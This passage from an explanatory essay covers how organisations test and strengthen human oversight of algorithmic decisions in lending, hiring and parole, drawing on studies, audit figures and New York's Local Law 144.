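Causal power means the reviewer can change the outcome, which she can't do if the stop button is broken or the office ignores her override. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the case, the risk and her options to see when and how to act. Self-control means she can choose an action and carry it out, which is hard if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk, not just clear the queue.

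The clerk who couldn't accept proof of insurance on a phone lacked causal power. The lung pathologists had the power and the training to correct the AI, but they mostly didn't know the answer either on the slides it got wrong. A loan reviewer who sees one file at a time has no epistemic access to a disparity between groups, however long she studies the file.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a reviewer whose job is too dull for anyone to stay alert isn't responsible for what she misses, so a deployer can't fairly hire her to take the blame. They find little in the EU's AI Act about reviewers' intentions, although these can easily conflict. For example, a manager who must invite only the best candidates has a reason not to correct unfairness if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

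Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the conditions vague about how much knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A deployer therefore has to test whether its reviewers know enough, since a job description can't establish this.

### One hiring system, step by step

Gaube and colleagues turn conditions like these into a template for planning oversight. One of their examples is a system that scores job interviews applicants film themselves. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to meet. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and those errors can lower their scores.

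Three people oversee the system, and each follows the same steps of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose a Polish engineer records her answers on an old phone and scores 41 per cent. The hiring manager monitors individual applicants with a tool that warns of bad sound and likely transcription errors. The manager sees a warning, plays the recording and finds that the software transcribed "I led the team" as "I left the team". She assesses the score as unreliable, decides not to use it, rates the answers herself and reports the problem.

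A technician monitors scores across groups of applicants. If non-native speakers' scores have fallen, he can warn the others and stop the scoring. A compliance officer then judges whether the problem is about fairness. She can also stop the system, and she suggests repairs. So the manager's report may do more good than the manager's correction, which helps only one engineer.

When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The example sets no fixed threshold for stopping the system and leaves the decision to each person's discretion. It would help to require the technician to stop the scoring when transcription errors for any group exceed a set limit.

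The example has other weak points. The hiring manager also answers for filling jobs quickly, so her duties conflict, much as Sterz and colleagues describe. A live warning tool can only estimate transcription errors, because measuring them exactly requires a correct transcript, and its estimates may be worst for the accents that the software handles badly. Even a perfect transcript won't help if the model learned a bias from the 1,000 earlier applicants, and only the technician's figures could reveal that bias. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use the template, not whether companies that use it hire more fairly.

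### How to test a review process

The most direct test is to plant errors. The lender mixes invented files with known answers into a reviewer's queue, and counts how many wrong recommendations she catches (d) and how many correct ones she overturns (f). Airports do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The planted errors should be as rare and as subtle as real ones, because people find errors more easily when they are common. Keeping them rare makes the test slow, and even 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 30 of them, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent.

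Planted errors show what reviewers notice, but the lender needs the three-way trial described earlier to learn what happens to real decisions. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended that the act require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems and bar the use of any system whose biases reviewers couldn't prevent. The final act doesn't require such trials.

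Counting overrides takes much less work, but the count alone can't show whether review is effective. Suppose the lender's system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and two teams of reviewers each overturn 5 per cent of its outputs.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overturned | 500 | 500 |
| AI errors corrected | 400 | 25 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 100 | 475 |
| Errors left after review | 200 | 950 |

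Team 1 cuts the errors by more than half, while Team 2 nearly doubles them. Team 2 would have done just as well by choosing 500 files at random. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the teams apart, and telling both to override more will lead Team 1 to remove more errors and Team 2 to add more.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment in which 290 people looked for themes in texts with different kinds of AI help or none, used a method that separates skill from readiness to say yes. Applied to reviewers, skill is:

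sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Team 1 catches 80 per cent of the errors and overturns about 1 per cent of the correct outputs, so its sensitivity is about 3.1. Team 2 overturns 5 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the correct outputs, so its sensitivity is zero.

The accuracy of overrides is a more useful measure than their number, but it doesn't account for the errors reviewers miss. If a team overturns only the ten most blatant of 500 errors, all its overrides are correct, but 490 errors remain. The lender should ask independent experts to decide a random sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the AI, as well as a sample of overrides, without telling them what anyone else decided. If reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, the lender can also use a measure from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026),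 the share of final decisions that are right when the person and the AI initially disagreed.

All these figures need a breakdown by group. Suppose groups A and B each had 250 of the 500 original errors and 50 of the 100 that Team 1 created. If 240 of the team's 400 corrections went to group A and 160 to group B, 60 errors remain in group A and 140 in group B. The team has then cut total errors from 500 to 200 but created a disparity that the AI didn't have.

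### What helps reviewers

Asking people to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer is among the better-supported ways to improve review. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which this technique, called cognitive forcing, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three versions of it failed among 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counted both missed errors and needless corrections in AI-written plans and drafts, and found few significant differences between cognitive forcing methods.

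The physicians in the skin disease experiment also answered first, and still gave up some right answers. Judging first takes as long as deciding without AI and may make people too attached to their own view. The European recruiters and bankers stated their preferences first and then largely ignored good advice.

More time would surely help a doctor who has 1.2 seconds per claim. It is less clear whether a reviewer with ten minutes would do better with twenty, because the field studies in Colorado and Denmark didn't randomise time. The lender could give reviewers 33 minutes per file without hiring anyone by having them read only the 3,000 refusals instead of all 10,000 files, but then they would never see a bad approval.

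Explanations do not always stop reviewers from relying too heavily on an AI system. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, a reviewer can take seconds to check a note that points to a payslip the system read as zero, but a list of twelve weighted factors does little to help them check a 14 per cent risk of default. Explanations may work better with guidance on how to use them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

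Protecting a reviewer's authority to disagree has the least direct evidence behind it. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let errors through, though a similar hurdle didn't stop the hotline staff in Allegheny County from overriding. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. In the meantime, the lender could ask reviewers for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing.

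Reviewers also need to keep the skills that make their disagreement useful. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode these skills, and cite a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but a lender would be wise to have its reviewers decide some files without the system.

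### Showing people the AI's bias

Most AI explanations concern accuracy, but *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested one that told people how biased the AI was. In the study, 48 Americans without expertise decided whether to grant parole. Half were Black and half were white, with equal numbers of men and women. The researchers took cases from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, added photographs, and copied each criminal history across both races and sexes so that no group had a worse record.

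Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of the three conditions varied. The chart showed how much the AI supposedly discriminated by race, in which direction, and which facts contributed to the bias. In the table, a gap is the average difference in how a participant treated two groups, regardless of which group was treated worse.

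| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in parole denials by sex | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
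| Gap in accuracy expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart reduced both sex and race bias compared with people deciding alone. The gaps in denials, in accuracy and in how often people refused parole to someone who wouldn't have reoffended all fell by a statistically significant amount. The improvement over the AI without the chart was marginal. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and found the system harder to use.

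The last row of the table is a serious problem for this conclusion. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time for every group will do better with one group than another in a small set of cases, just by luck. The average gap is about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions and about 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the accuracy gaps they measured are no larger than luck would produce. A fair test would use the same number of decisions in every condition.

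Even if the effect is real, it didn't come from participants spotting biased recommendations. The researchers balanced the recommendations across groups and made half of them wrong, so the AI was no better than chance. They also generated the charts at random, so a warning of high bias did not reflect any real bias in the recommendation beside it. The chart could at most have worked as a reminder, as the implicit association test may have done in the hiring experiment. This study didn't test whether professionals can use accurate information about a real system's bias.

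### Approval before use

Better reviewers also cannot settle whether an organisation should use a system at all. Green describes how facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. It might still have produced useful leads if officers had treated each match as a weak clue. But the chief, not the detective, was responsible for the decision to use it in a mostly Black city when it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

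Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight" of government algorithms, which requires an agency to justify a system before using it. The agency first writes a report on whether the use crosses a "red line", as predictive policing does, and so would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. If it doesn't, the agency also reports how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

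| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly people decide, with AI only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only AI decides | Mainly people decide, with AI only where research shows a benefit |

For the council's housing benefit, the question of whether a flat is empty belongs in the left column of the table, and the question of whether looking after a neighbour's children is a good reason belongs in the right column.

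The agency must also show that people and the algorithm can work together, if that is the plan. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will do the job. He also suggests continued monitoring after launch, including checking overrides for racial disparities. Many of the policies he surveyed already required an impact assessment of the algorithm, but none required testing the algorithm and its users together.

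The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires a public meeting and then the city council's approval before departments use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final decision takes them into account.

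A small county can't afford to run experiments on every piece of software. Green limits the requirement to high-stakes uses, and counties that buy the same tool could share results, though staff and local rules differ. Delay can also do harm. If the risk score in Colorado did reduce injuries to children, waiting a year for approval would have allowed injuries that the score could have prevented. But that county used the score for a random selection of families, and a limited trial like this can provide evidence while some people already benefit.

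Capture is harder to prevent. The agency that wants the system writes the case for it, probably with figures from the vendor, and council members may not know what to ask. Testers whom the council chooses and pays would help. Green accepts that robust public participation is still an open challenge. His proposal also requires agencies to justify the algorithm but not the existing way of deciding, which may be worse. An agency's report should measure the existing process too.

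### What happened to New York's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains the main measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool picks 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

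For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some don't use such tools and those that do decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An outsider can't tell whether a company doesn't need an audit or is avoiding one.

The city's own inspectors did little better. In December 2025 the state Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes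 an enforcement agency with more money and staff and a tougher approach in general. These changes are too recent to show up in compliance figures.

Full compliance wouldn't have made the audits reliable either. For tools that score candidates, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity, yet if the employer interviews the top 20, no woman gets an interview. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would miss any disparity that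 recruiters create by overriding it.

New York's results are evidence less against audits in general than against a duty that companies apply to themselves, with weak inspection and no standard to meet. A stronger version would require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, and would measure who gets the job. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe a more direct rule in Illinois, which since January 2026 has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notice.

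### Repair and withdrawal

An audit helps people a system has already harmed only if someone is required to act on its findings. Suppose the lender's audit finds that the system misreads parental leave and has wrongly refused 60 people. Without waiting for complaints, the lender can search its records for them, offer each a new decision, and compensate them for losses such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan. Australia eventually refunded Robodebt debts this way.

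The lender should also decide before launch when it would switch the system off, for instance if wrongful refusals in any group rise above the level its underwriters produced without AI, because managers who have already spent the budget and promised savings will find reasons to wait for another quarter's figures. The lender can switch the system off only if someone can still do the work. If it has dismissed its underwriters, it would have to stop lending while it hired new ones, so it may keep using a system it knows is unfair.
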